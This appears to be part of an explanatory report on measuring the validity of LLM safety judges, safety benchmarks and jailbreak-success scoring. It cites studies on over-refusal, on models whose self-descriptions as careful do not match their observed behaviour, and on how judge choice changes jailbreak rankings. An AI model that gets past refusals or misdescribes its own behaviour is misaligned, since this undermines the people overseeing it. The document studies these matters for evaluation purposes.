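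The third criterion, which is harder to meet, is that a score should correlate more strongly with another method's measure of the same trait than with the same method's measures of other traits. Hate passes, because the judge's hate score correlates at 0.66 with human ratings of hate and at 0.48 and 0.60 with the judge's other scores. Danger passes narrowly, because the judge's danger score correlates at 0.58 with human ratings of danger and at 0.55 with the judge's manipulation score. Manipulation clearly fails, because the judge's manipulation score correlates at only 0.30 with human ratings of manipulation, but at 0.55 with the judge's danger score and 0.60 with its hate score.

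The last criterion is that the pattern of correlations between traits should be similar whichever method does the measuring. If hateful answers really are more likely to be manipulative than dangerous, both the judge and the human ratings should show this. In the example, hate and manipulation are the most closely related pair within the judge, within the human ratings, and in both sets of correlations across methods. The order of the other two pairs changes once, by a margin of 0.01. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) summarises this criterion by correlating one method's between-trait values with another's. The result in the example is 0.98, but this is weak evidence because it is calculated from only three pairs of traits. The paper also compares the average size of the values, which in the example is 0.54 for the judge and 0.22 for the people.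 The judge can therefore show the same pattern as the people but have a much larger method effect.

Danger and hate meet all four criteria, but manipulation does not. The developer could report the judge's danger and hate scores separately but should not present its manipulation score as a measure of manipulation.

### Whether rater error explains the failure

The people's manipulation ratings have a reliability of only 0.50, so the judge could not have correlated with them very strongly. Applying the correction for attenuation to the three same-trait correlations gives

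$$\frac{0.58}{\sqrt{0.90 \times 0.72}} \approx 0.72, \qquad \frac{0.66}{\sqrt{0.92 \times 0.76}} \approx 0.79, \qquad \frac{0.30}{\sqrt{0.88 \times 0.50}} \approx 0.45$$

for danger, hate and manipulation. The correlations within the judge need the same correction, but they rise less because the judge's scores contain little random error. Its manipulation score then correlates at 0.62 with its danger score and 0.67 with its hate score. Both are still far above 0.45. For rater error alone to account for the gap, the reliability of the people's manipulation ratings would have to be below about 0.23, less than half the figure in the table.

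The correction does widen danger's narrow margin on the third criterion, from 0.58 against 0.55 to 0.72 against 0.62. The uncorrected comparison understated the margin because the human raters' random error lowers the 0.58 but not the 0.55.

Manipulation's margin on the second criterion also grows, from 0.02 to about 0.10. The judge's manipulation score therefore probably contains some information specific to manipulation, but more that it shares with the other two scores. Rewriting the judge's instructions might make the specific part easier to detect. Campbell and Fiske wanted researchers to use the matrix this way, to decide which methods to replace and which concepts to define more sharply, and they thought it was too early to summarize the matrix in a single statistic.

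We can't tell from this failure whether the judge or the human raters are at fault. Untrained raters may miss subtle manipulation, and if they do, a better judge would not have agreed with them much more.

Results this lopsided are common in real data. In a 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske re-examined, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. The children's ratings of different traits correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78, but their ratings of each trait correlated with its word-test score at only 0.10 to 0.16. The word test was very unreliable, but correcting for that raises the highest of these last correlations only to 0.28.

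### Choosing the traits

A matrix can show that a score differs from the other traits in it, but not from traits nobody measured. Campbell and Fiske give the example of social poise, which a test can easily distinguish from aesthetic interests but should also distinguish from leadership. Manipulation and bomb-making instructions are similarly easy to tell apart. A developer learns more by comparing manipulation with traits a judge might mistake for it, such as flattery, emotional warmth or honest but forceful argument.

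Some of the most useful comparison traits are features of an answer other than harm, such as its length, its fluency or whether it contains an apology. A matrix that includes these features can show whether a judge's harm scores follow them, but only if the features vary independently of harm in the sample. Campbell and Fiske also advise including at least two traits that should be unrelated, because a substantial correlation between them suggests that the method is causing it.

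Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and adapted the logic of the matrix to the resulting model rankings. They suspected that the accuracy score of BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, measures reasoning. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must decide who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model may choose John, but so may a model that reads carelessly. BBQ accuracy's correlation with reasoning benchmarks was on average 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). A study that compared BBQ only with other tests of harm could not have found this. The same test supported a benchmark of over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests, because it was much closer to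 others of its kind than to any capability benchmark.

The traits also need narrow definitions. Desai and colleagues grouped benchmarks under broad labels such as bias, refusal and safety detection, and found that two benchmarks with the same label often ranked models in unrelated or even opposite orders. They don't conclude that the benchmarks are bad, because designers may have used one word for several properties. In a matrix, such a mismatch would look like a failure of convergence. For example, if the judge's rubric defines manipulation as exploiting someone's emotions and the raters' instructions define it as deception, we should expect a low correlation between their scores.

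Desai and colleagues correlate scores across models, so their results apply to ranking models. The invented example correlates scores across responses, which is appropriate for a judge that will screen individual responses.

### Choosing the methods

The two methods should have as little in common as possible apart from the trait they measure. Campbell and Fiske examined a study in which 124 trainee psychologists rated themselves and were rated by teammates and staff. For assertiveness, staff and teammate ratings correlated at 0.71, while teammate and self-ratings correlated at 0.46. The staff had seen the teammates' ratings before making their own, which may have raised the first correlation. It is unclear by how much, because staff and teammates were also both rating someone else, and both scores combined the views of three people. To keep the methods separate in a safety study, human raters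 should not see the automated judge's verdict before giving their own.

Two LLM judges from different companies are less independent than they look. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 the same 300 pairs of answers from a safety dataset and compared their choices with its reference labels. The judges matched the labels on 71% of pairs on average, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.60. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much information as

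$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k - 1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Three judges were therefore worth about 1.4. Some of the shared errors may lie in the labels, since three accurate judges would all disagree with a label that was wrong.

Adding more judges does little to fix this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine LLMs from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority vote of 100 people on each of 1,000 items. The nine judges provided as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Human annotators also share errors, but considerably fewer, and their equivalent figure was between 4.0 and 5.8 across this dataset and two others. The task was unrelated to safety, and several of the models are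 now old. However, the newer judges that Hossain and colleagues tested shared even more of their errors, although they were more accurate on a general test.

In the invented study, a second LLM judge might correlate with the first at 0.80 on manipulation only because both react to a hostile tone. If the developer entered the second judge in the matrix as a separate method, it would appear to confirm the score that the human ratings call into question. The comparison would still have some use. A shared method raises all the correlations between two judges, including those for different traits, so the developer could check whether the same-trait correlations are higher than the others, but their size would be inflated. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses human ratings as its main criterion for this reason, and treats LLM judges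 as a secondary source that may share biases with the models they rate.

Desai and colleagues compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. They found that the similarity of two benchmarks' rankings was better predicted by whether both used an LLM judge than by whether both targeted the same concept. A developer who uses one LLM judge for every trait should expect the shared judge alone to produce some correlation between the scores.

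Human ratings also have method effects. In another study that Campbell and Fiske describe, observers watched group discussions and, in a single task, rated each participant's popularity and expansiveness (how many others the person liked). The two ratings correlated at 0.84. When the measures came from separate tasks, the correlation was 0.47 for judgments by other participants and 0.32 for self-reports. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied measurement theory to the scoring of text summaries and found that human ratings of supposedly separate qualities were also entangled.

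Human raters can show more halo than LLM judges. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how strongly a rater's scores for different traits of an essay correlate beyond what the statistical model predicts. On one set of essays, this residual correlation had a median of 0.19 across LLM judges, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On another set, the figures were 0.37 for the judges and 0.53 and 0.59 for the human raters. Essay marking differs from safety rating, but the result is a reason not to assume that the human ratings in a safety matrix are free of halo. In the invented example, the human ratings show little sign of halo, which is one reason the high correlations among the judge's own scores look suspicious.

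Asking for one trait at a time may reduce the halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its LLM judges assess each criterion in a separate request, following earlier work on halo in people and in models. A safety study could do the same with its judge and give each human rater only one trait to rate, so that a rater's opinion of how hateful a response is can't influence their rating of how manipulative it is. This takes more raters or more of their time, but halo caused by rating many traits on one form is hard to separate out later.

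Campbell and Fiske considered two clearly different methods enough for a first test of convergence. A third method helps when the first two disagree. For danger, an expert could check whether the instructions work, and for manipulation, an experiment could record whether people change their minds.

### Cut-offs, samples and related traits

Campbell and Fiske don't specify how large a same-trait correlation should be, or by how much it should exceed the others, so researchers set their own thresholds. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), which compared two questionnaires, requires a trait's correlation across methods to exceed its baseline values by more than 0.40 on average. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) requires LLM judges to correlate with human consensus scores at 0.80 or more, citing a convention that calls such values very strong. In the invented study, all three traits fail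 the 0.80 rule. Hate passes the 0.40 rule with a difference of 0.435, and danger narrowly fails it with 0.39. Manipulation fails both rules, with a correlation of 0.30 and a difference of 0.075.

A developer can avoid most of this arbitrariness by comparing values within the matrix and reporting the uncertainty of each comparison. Marsh and colleagues turn the criteria into significance tests, using statistical models that first remove random error. Their example covers 18,047 students and five traits, such as confidence and enjoyment, each measured in five school subjects, which serve as the methods. Correlations for the same trait in different subjects averaged 0.43, which was 0.28 above the baseline. They were only 0.04 higher than the correlations between different traits in the same subject. That difference is very small but almost certainly real, because with so many students the standard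 error was about 0.005.

The margin needed depends on how the scores will be used. It must be wide if hate and manipulation scores are published separately. It can be narrower for a filter that blocks a reply for any kind of harm, but if the manipulation score mostly tracks hate, the filter will miss polite manipulation.

The values also depend on the sample. Correlations shrink when responses vary little on a trait and grow when a researcher picks extreme cases. If *u* is the spread of one score in the new sample divided by its spread in the old one, and the relationship is linear with even scatter, a correlation *r* becomes

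$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

Halving the spread of the judge's danger scores would reduce their correlation with human danger ratings from 0.58 to 0.34. The judge's own correlation between danger and manipulation would also fall, from 0.55 to 0.31, so it would still be the smaller of the two. Comparisons between correlations in a matrix are therefore more reliable than the individual values, provided that the restricted range affects both correlations. Campbell and Fiske considered uneven restriction the greater problem. If a developer draws all 600 responses from a manipulation test, they will vary widely in manipulation but hardly at all in danger, and the danger measure will appear to fail. Drawing responses from tests of all three harms, along with ordinary conversations, prevents this. Repeating the analysis on the kind of traffic the judge will score also helps.

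The hardest objection to answer is that different harms do occur together. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.72 between models' scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks, and their resistance to jailbreaks, after adjusting for general knowledge. The estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97, but both measures involve compliance with harmful requests, so they should correlate highly even if both are sound. Similarly, Desai and colleagues found that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones (over-refusal), yet a developer needs to measure both.

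If two traits really overlap, the overlap should appear whichever method measures them. In the invented study, the judge's scores for hate and manipulation correlate at 0.60, but the human ratings for the two harms correlate at only 0.25. Pairing one method's hate scores with the other's manipulation scores gives correlations of 0.24 and 0.28. Correcting for random error raises these three lower correlations to between 0.34 and 0.41, still well below the judge's corrected 0.67. The two harms may well be related, but much less closely than the judge's scores suggest.

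This reasoning fails if both methods share a bias. Campbell and Fiske discuss a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge with verbal and pictorial questions, in which one general factor accounted for an estimated 61% of the systematic variance. That factor could have been practical ability or skill at multiple-choice questions, which both formats used. They concluded that telling which would require more distinct methods and more distinct traits. In a safety study, researchers can also write responses that separate the harms, such as a courteous message that exploits someone's loneliness and a crude insult that doesn't try to persuade anyone. If the judge gives the insult the higher manipulation score, how often the two harms occur together cannot fully explain the overlap in its scores.

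## How much of a safety score comes from the method that produced it?

In the invented study of 600 chatbot responses, an LLM judge's scores for danger, hate and manipulation correlated with one another much more strongly than people's ratings of the same harms did. With a simple model of how a score arises, we can use that excess correlation to estimate method variance, the variance in scores that comes from the way of measuring rather than from the responses.

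### Splitting a score into trait, method and error

Write the score that method *m* gives a response for trait *t* as

$$X_{tm} = \lambda_{tm} T_t + \gamma_{tm} M_m + E_{tm}$$

Here *T* is how much of the trait the response has, *M* is anything that moves all of one method's scores together, such as a general impression that a response is bad, and *E* is random error. If the scores, *T* and *M* each have a variance of 1, and *T*, *M* and *E* are uncorrelated, then λ² is the share of a score's variance that comes from the trait and γ² is the share that comes from the method.

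The judge's scores for two different traits correlate partly because the traits occur together and partly because both scores come from the judge. When one score comes from the judge and the other from people, only the traits can make them correlate. Subtracting the average judge-human correlation from the average correlation within one method therefore gives roughly the share of variance that comes from that method. This is 0.33 for the judge (0.54 − 0.21) and 0.01 for the human raters (0.22 − 0.21). By this estimate, about a third of the variance in the judge's scores comes from its general impression of a response, compared with almost none of the variance in the human ratings.

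The same subtraction for each pair of traits gives 0.29 for danger and hate, 0.36 for danger and manipulation, and 0.34 for hate and manipulation. Each difference is the product of two method weights, and solving the three together gives method shares of 0.31 for danger, 0.27 for hate and 0.42 for manipulation. The general impression accounts for the largest share of the manipulation score, which had already failed the tests of the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

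These figures depend on several assumptions. The subtraction, for example, assumes that the judge's scores and the human ratings are equally sensitive to the traits. This assumption matters little, because the reliabilities and the other correlations limit how much the two can differ in sensitivity. Any average method share between 0.29 and 0.34 would fit the matrix.

The assumption that the two methods have unrelated biases matters more. If a polite tone sways both the judge and the human raters, the correlations between them also contain some method variance. The subtraction removes that variance along with the effect of the traits, so the true method share is above 0.33. The method effect must also be unrelated to the traits. If the judge's general impression depends mainly on how dangerous a response is, this assumption fails, and its scores can't be cleanly divided into trait and method.

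### Factor models and why they often fail

In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers specify which traits and methods influence each score, and software estimates all the weights at once, looking for those that best reproduce the observed correlations. The fullest version lets traits correlate with other traits and methods with other methods, but it often has no unique solution, which is called a failure of identification.

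With three traits and two methods, the model has more unknowns than correlations to estimate them from. The six scores produce 15 correlations, but there are 16 unknowns: six trait weights, six method weights, three correlations between traits and one between methods. Adding a third method gives 36 correlations and only 24 unknowns, but the model can still lack a unique solution. Suppose all the trait weights are equal, as are all the method weights, all the correlations between traits and all the correlations between methods. The correlation matrix then contains only three different values, however large it is: for example, 0.50 for the same trait across methods, 0.45 for different traits within a method, and 0.20 when both differ. The model still has four unknowns, so more than one set of values fits perfectly.

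| | One solution | Another solution |
|---|---|---|
| Trait share | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Method share | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Error share | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Correlation between traits | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Correlation between methods | 0 | 0.38 |

More data would not help to choose between them. Better estimates of reliability would not help either, because the error share is the same in both. Real weights are never exactly equal, so software usually returns an answer. But when the weights are close to equal, the answer is unstable and may include impossible values such as a negative variance.

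In 2000, the psychologist Michael Eid proposed getting around this by picking one method as the reference and giving it no method factor. If human ratings are the reference, the trait is defined as the stable part of those ratings. The judge's method factor is then the stable part of its scores that human ratings of the same trait cannot predict.

In the invented study, the judge's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.72 for danger, 0.79 for hate and 0.45 for manipulation, after correction for random error. Squaring these correlations shows that the human ratings predict 52%, 62% and 20% of the stable variance in the judge's scores. The parts they don't predict correlate with one another at 0.70 to 0.78, so most of the difference between the judge's scores and the human ratings is common to all three harms, as it would be if the judge's scores reflected a general impression.

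But the solution depends on the choice of reference. If the judge detects subtle manipulation that untrained raters miss, Eid's model counts the judge's extra information as method variance. It also counts any halo effect in the human ratings as part of the trait. The 80% of the manipulation score that people don't predict is therefore not all error. A developer who has expert ratings of the same responses could use those as the reference instead and see how much of the 80% remains.

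### Checks that need only one method

Many developers have only a judge's scores. Questionnaire researchers are often in a similar position, and they use two checks that need several questions about each trait but no second method. One is the Fornell-Larcker rule, which requires a trait's average variance extracted to exceed its squared correlation with every other trait. The average variance extracted is the average share of variance in the trait's questions that the trait explains.

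Henseler, Ringle and Sarstedt (2015), in *A New Criterion for Assessing Discriminant Validity in Variance-Based Structural Equation Modeling*, proposed the heterotrait-monotrait ratio as an alternative. It compares the average correlation between questions about different traits with the average correlation between questions about the same trait:

$$\text{HTMT}_{ij} = \frac{\bar{r}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\bar{r}_{ii}\,\bar{r}_{jj}}}$$

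A ratio near 1 means that the questions don't distinguish the two traits. *Validity and Reliability of the Scale Internet Users' Information Privacy Concern (IUIPC)* (2020) requires a ratio below 0.85, while *Investigating the Role of Cultural Values in Adopting Large Language Models* (2024) treats anything above 0.90 as a failure. *Measuring AI Leadership* (2026), which validates a questionnaire about organisations, requires the ratio to be below 0.85 and the upper end of its 95% bootstrap interval to be below 0.90. Bootstrapping recalculates the ratio on many random resamples of the data.

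Suppose a judge answers three questions about hate and three about manipulation for each response. The answers correlate at 0.70 on average within hate, 0.60 within manipulation and 0.52 between the two. The ratio is 0.52/√(0.70 × 0.60), or 0.80, which passes. If all the questions about a trait reflect it equally well, the average variance extracted equals the average correlation within the trait, so it is 0.70 for hate and 0.60 for manipulation. The squared correlation between the traits is about 0.80², or 0.64, so hate passes the Fornell-Larcker rule and manipulation fails it. Because the two rules can disagree about the same answers, a developer should choose one before seeing the results.

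The ratio also relies on the questions being equally good. *HTMT2* points out that they rarely are and replaces the formula's ordinary averages with geometric ones, which allow for questions that differ in quality.

Neither check can separate the traits from the judge, because the judge gives every answer. If its general impression of a response adds 0.30 to each correlation in the example, the ratio without that impression would be 0.22/√(0.40 × 0.30), or 0.64. A high ratio may therefore reflect the judge's general impression rather than overlap between the two harms. A low ratio shows only that the judge distinguishes two things, which may not be what people mean by hate and manipulation.

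*Measuring AI Leadership* partly addresses the shared-method problem by asking respondents about their colour preferences, which are unrelated to the subject and serve as a marker variable. It then recalculates the ratios after removing the variance that the other answers share with the marker. A developer could similarly have the judge rate a feature of each response that is unrelated to harm, although this removes only bias that also affects the marker.

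### Why a few dozen models are few

A common rule of thumb is to fit confirmatory factor models to at least 200 cases, or about ten for each quantity the model estimates. With three traits and three methods, the full model estimates 33 quantities, including nine error variances, so it would need about 330 cases. A developer can collect that many responses, though paying several people to rate each one for every harm is expensive. Getting enough cases is harder for studies that compare whole AI models, because each AI model is a single case.

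With 25 models, an observed correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.69. With 600 responses, the interval is 0.33 to 0.47. Most of the calculations above subtract or divide correlations, which generally makes the result even less certain. Models from one developer also share training data and methods, so 25 models provide less information than 25 independent cases would.

### Halo and severity in LLM judges

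In *LLM Judges as Raters*, 12 LLMs marked 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. The study's human raters showed more halo than nearly all of the LLM judges.

The comparison planned in advance had suggested the opposite, with halo averaging 0.26 for the LLMs and 0.15 for the trained raters. But there the LLMs had scored Portuguese essays on one set of qualities, and the people had scored English essays on another. The result reversed when both scored the same essays on the same qualities. The figures for the same human raters also rose, from 0–0.26 to 0.36–0.59, because the second analysis included the LLMs' scores along with theirs. A halo figure from one study therefore can't be compared with one from another, and the paper leaves open whether people or LLMs show more halo.

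The study's test of a remedy is more useful for developers. Asking six cheaper judges to rate each quality in a separate request cut their median halo from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of them.

Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeanLLM*, also found more overlap in human ratings than in an LLM's. They studied feedback that LLM tutors wrote on computer science assignments, scored on 16 features such as specificity and tone. Human scores for several features were positively correlated with each other, while most of the LLM reviewer's scores were almost unrelated. But the people rated 200 pieces of feedback, and the LLM rated a separate 2,000 from a different set of tutors. On the features that describe content, the LLM gave at least nine of the ten tutors it assessed, and probably all ten, averages above 90 out of 100. Scores that barely vary can't correlate strongly, so the difference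 in correlations may be due as much to the samples as to the raters.

Correlations miss another method effect entirely. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the strictest judge marked the Portuguese essays an average of 189 points below the human scores on a 1,000-point scale, and the most lenient marked them 30 points above. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. Because all 12 judges marked the same 977 essays three times, the study could divide the variance in the scores by source:

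| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays and between essay topics | 60.2% |
| Overall strictness of the judge | 16.7% |
| A judge's reaction to particular essays or topics | 15.3% |
| Differences between repeated runs | 7.8% |

The choice of judge accounts for 32% of the variance, and half of that would not appear in a correlation matrix. Averaging repeated runs reduces only one component of the variance, which accounts for 7.8%. The shares could differ in a safety study, but the same design would work if several judges scored the same responses more than once.

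A judge's strictness matters whenever a score has a fixed cut-off. In the essay study, scores fell by 133 points when the Claude model grading the essays was replaced with its next version. A developer that updated its safety judge in the same way could get different results for an unchanged model. Scoring the same set of responses with both versions of the judge would reveal the shift. In the essay study, 20 essays were enough to give at least an 86% chance of detecting each of four of the five version changes.

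### Self-report, LLM judges and people

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* compares models' self-reports with ratings by LLM judges and by people. Each model answered 300 questionnaire items about its own behaviour 30 times. The answers yielded five traits, including guardedness (caution and refusal), verbosity and responsiveness. The models then answered 20 ordinary prompts, five times each. A panel of three LLM judges rated all 2,500 replies on the same traits, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

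People and judges agreed moderately about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51 across the five traits. The models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average (interval −0.07 to 0.18). Random error in the questionnaire can't explain the low correlation, because its reliability was at least 0.93 for every trait. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average. Most of the stable variance in the self-reports therefore comes from something other than the behaviour that people saw. Safety training may teach models to describe themselves as careful assistants whether or not they act that way.

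For responsiveness, the self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only at 0.18 with the human ratings. Correcting for random error in both measures raises the correlation with human ratings to just 0.26. A shared notion of a good assistant may shape both how LLMs describe themselves and how they judge others. If so, a developer who validated the questionnaire against LLM judges alone would mistake a shared bias for evidence of validity. However, this was one trait of five, the difference was only just significant (*p* = 0.04) without correction for multiple tests, and a single factor behind all three methods would also fit the data. Reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models, by the paper's estimate.

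When rating verbosity, people may have relied on length nearly as much as LLM judges did, so the judges' scores may not be a clear case of method variance. The judges' ratings correlated with word count at 0.87 and people's at 0.44, which the paper attributes to the judges' known bias towards length. But the human ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, and correcting for that raises their correlation with word count to about 0.79.

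### How many properties safety benchmarks measure

If benchmarks all measured one property called safety, models that did well on one would do well on the rest. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested this on eight benchmarks. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, gives each model an ability *θ* and each prompt a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which is how sharply the prompt separates stronger models from weaker ones. The probability that a model passes is

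$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

The researchers estimated the ability of each of 134 models on each of eight benchmarks, then looked for factors behind the correlations between benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three 77%. They prefer three factors, but one of their statistical tests supports two, and they acknowledge that the data can't settle the question.

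The three factors follow the scoring methods at least as closely as they follow the subjects of the benchmarks.

| Factor | Benchmark | What it tests | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | LLM judge |
| Refusal strictness | SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned LLM |
| Refusal strictness | AHB | Refusing harmful requests | LLM judge |
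| Refusal strictness | OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | LLM judge |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Trained text-comparison model |
| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String match |
| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | Contextual harm in health | String match |

AdvBench has the same purpose as HarmBench, yet it falls into a group with a health benchmark that also uses string matching. Do-Not-Answer, another test of refusals, falls into a group with a test of truthfulness. Each benchmark has only one scorer, so the data can't separate what the benchmark tests from how it is scored. The paper names the groups after their content, which surely explains some of the grouping. HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard have a strong negative correlation, as they should if models that refuse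 harmful requests more often also refuse harmless ones more often. But a judge that mistook one model's style for refusal would produce the same pattern by raising that model's HarmBench score and lowering its OR-Bench-Hard score. Rescoring the stored answers to all the refusal benchmarks with one judge, and then with a string match, would show how much of the grouping comes from the scorers.

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by studying one benchmark with one scoring procedure. They used results for 81 models on 398 HarmBench prompts from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. The prompts consisted of 199 direct harmful requests, 99 with a longer context, and 100 that ask for copyrighted text. Two LLM judges scored every answer, and an answer passed only if both gave it a perfect score.

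Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results and checked how well statistical models with one or more abilities predicted them. The best single-ability model gave the actual results an average probability (a geometric mean) of 72%, and a model with separate abilities for the three types of prompt reached 77%. The abilities for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, but the copyright ability correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. That makes sense, because a language model can only reproduce a text it has memorised, regardless of how often it refuses.

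The evidence for a split among the other prompts is much weaker. Without the copyright prompts, moving from one ability to two raised the average probability from 74.6% to 75.7%. The two-ability model did better in all five random divisions of the data, but it was compared with a simpler single-ability model than the one that reached 72% on the full set. The difference is small enough that the more flexible single-ability model might have matched the two-ability model.

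A total score can also create apparent differences between developers. OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall ability had significantly different pass rates on 13 prompts. When Stewart and colleagues matched the models separately on each type of prompt, only one such difference remained. The companies' models may have different strengths that a total score hides. But the test could easily miss real differences because it included only 21 models from one company and 11 from the other, and matching models on narrower abilities can also hide such differences.

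### What follows for an overall safety score

Very different models can get the same total score. A model that refused all 298 harmful requests in this version of HarmBench but reproduced every copyrighted text would score 75%. A model that protected every copyrighted text but complied with 100 of the harmful requests would also score 75%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that averaging several benchmarks adds another distortion, because when benchmarks measure nearly the same thing, that thing is counted more than once. Model abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, for example, correlated at 0.89. Five of the eight benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests and only OR-Bench-Hard purely tests over-refusal, so a model could raise its average by refusing more of everything.

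Combining one judge's scores also increases the share of variance that comes from the method. The judge's general impression shifts all its scores in the same direction, while the traits and random errors partly cancel out. In the invented study, that share is about 33% for a single score and 47% for the sum of all three. The overall score would be more reliable than the individual scores, but it would also depend more on the judge.

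An overall score can still be useful if its makers treat it as a policy decision, for example by weighting each harm by how much damage they expect it to do. Such a score doesn't need to measure a single property, but its makers would have to justify the weights and publish the component scores so that readers with different priorities could recalculate the total.

### Factors across models and components within responses

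Factors found by comparing models may not match the components of harm in individual responses. Suppose 2% of one model's responses are dangerous and another 2% are hateful, while a less carefully trained model produces 20% of each, and no response is both. Across these and similar models, danger and hate rise together, so a factor analysis would find a single factor. Within the second model's responses, however, the correlation between them is −0.25. A developer who concluded that one score covered both harms would build a filter that missed one of them.

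An analysis across models can also miss differences between responses. If all models write equally usable instructions when they comply, usability can't appear as a factor, even if it varies greatly from one response to the next. Three other refusal tests on the HELM leaderboard had average pass rates of 92% to 94%, which left too little variation between models for Stewart and colleagues to analyse. To find the components that a response filter must detect, researchers need to analyse the scores of individual responses, separately for each model.

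## How well do automated judges of dangerous answers match human labels?

Researchers have compared many automated judges of dangerous answers with human labels on individual responses. Reported accuracy ranges from about 50% to about 95%. The HarmBench classifier alone scored 88% in one study and as low as 45% in another. Much of the gap comes from differences in which responses people labelled and what criteria they used.

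### From non-refusal to useful content

Many early jailbreak studies counted any reply that did not refuse as a success. Souly and colleagues tested that rule against 1,361 human-rated replies from four models, including Dolphin, whose makers had trained away its safety behaviour. Five people rated each reply from 1 to 5 for how fully it was jailbroken, and the researchers rescaled the median rating to run from 0 to 1. The rule, applied by searching for refusal phrases, scored replies 0.48 higher than the human raters did on average. Its ranking of the jailbreak methods also correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39).

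The likely reason is that jailbreaks that overcome refusals often make answers worse. Dolphin complies with or without a jailbreak, so a jailbreak can change only the quality of its answers. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to lower that quality, as well as GPT-4o's scores on 171 harmless exam questions. Counting non-refusals therefore gives the highest scores to jailbreaks that often produce the least useful answers.

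StrongREJECT, the judge the team built in response, gives refusals a zero and scores other replies by how specific and convincing they are. Two later studies count scores above 0.5 as successes and the rest as failures, so a reply rated 3 out of 5 for both qualities falls just short of success.

With GPT-4o-mini doing the rating, StrongREJECT scores averaged only 0.01 above the human ones, and the two rankings of jailbreaks correlated at 0.85. The correlation was 0.90 for a small model trained to imitate those scores and 0.82 for HarmBench's classifier. The average error on individual replies was 0.08, which understates the error on harder replies. The published averages imply that people gave about three-quarters of the replies a zero, and most of those are easy to score. On the remaining quarter or so, the error was 0.20, nearly one full step on the five-point scale, though none of the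 other eight automated scores did better.

Newer tests have mostly confirmed that structured scoring works. Mu ran six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies, using the same underlying model for the five judges that need one, so differences among those five come from their instructions and procedures. On a set of 400 replies that included refusals, StrongREJECT's accuracy was 89.5% and HarmBench's 88.3%. The best judge, at 92.3%, was JADES, which splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. The other set has 330 replies and no refusals, and people labelled 73 of them as successful jailbreaks. The published percentages imply these counts for three of the judges:

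| Judge | Successes caught, of 73 | False alarms | Accuracy | Share of flagged replies that were successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 67 | 10 | 95.2% | 87% |
| StrongREJECT | 65 | 15 | 93.0% | 81% |
| JailbreakBench | 55 | 30 | 85.5% | 65% |

JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, matches the human labels on 85.5% of replies, while a program that called every reply a failure would match 78%. More than a third of the successes the judge reports are false alarms. JADES makes only seven fewer errors than StrongREJECT on this set, a difference that could be due to chance. JADES also leads on the other set, but its own developers compiled that data.

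The choice of judge can reverse how attacks rank. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three small open models with 50 requests each. One family of attacks succeeded in 144 of 150 cases according to a keyword search, 94 according to a trained classifier, and 4 according to an LLM following StrongREJECT's instructions. It ranked first of the eight by the first two methods and last by the third. The researchers read one model's 50 replies to this family and found that 31 merely restated the request.

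No fixed adjustment would convert one of these scores into another. For a different attack, the classifier found no successes, while the LLM with StrongREJECT's instructions found 56 in 150. Nguyen and colleagues note that these disagreements don't show which judge is wrong, and that StrongREJECT's original validation may not hold when a different model applies its instructions.

### Near-chance accuracy on flagged outputs

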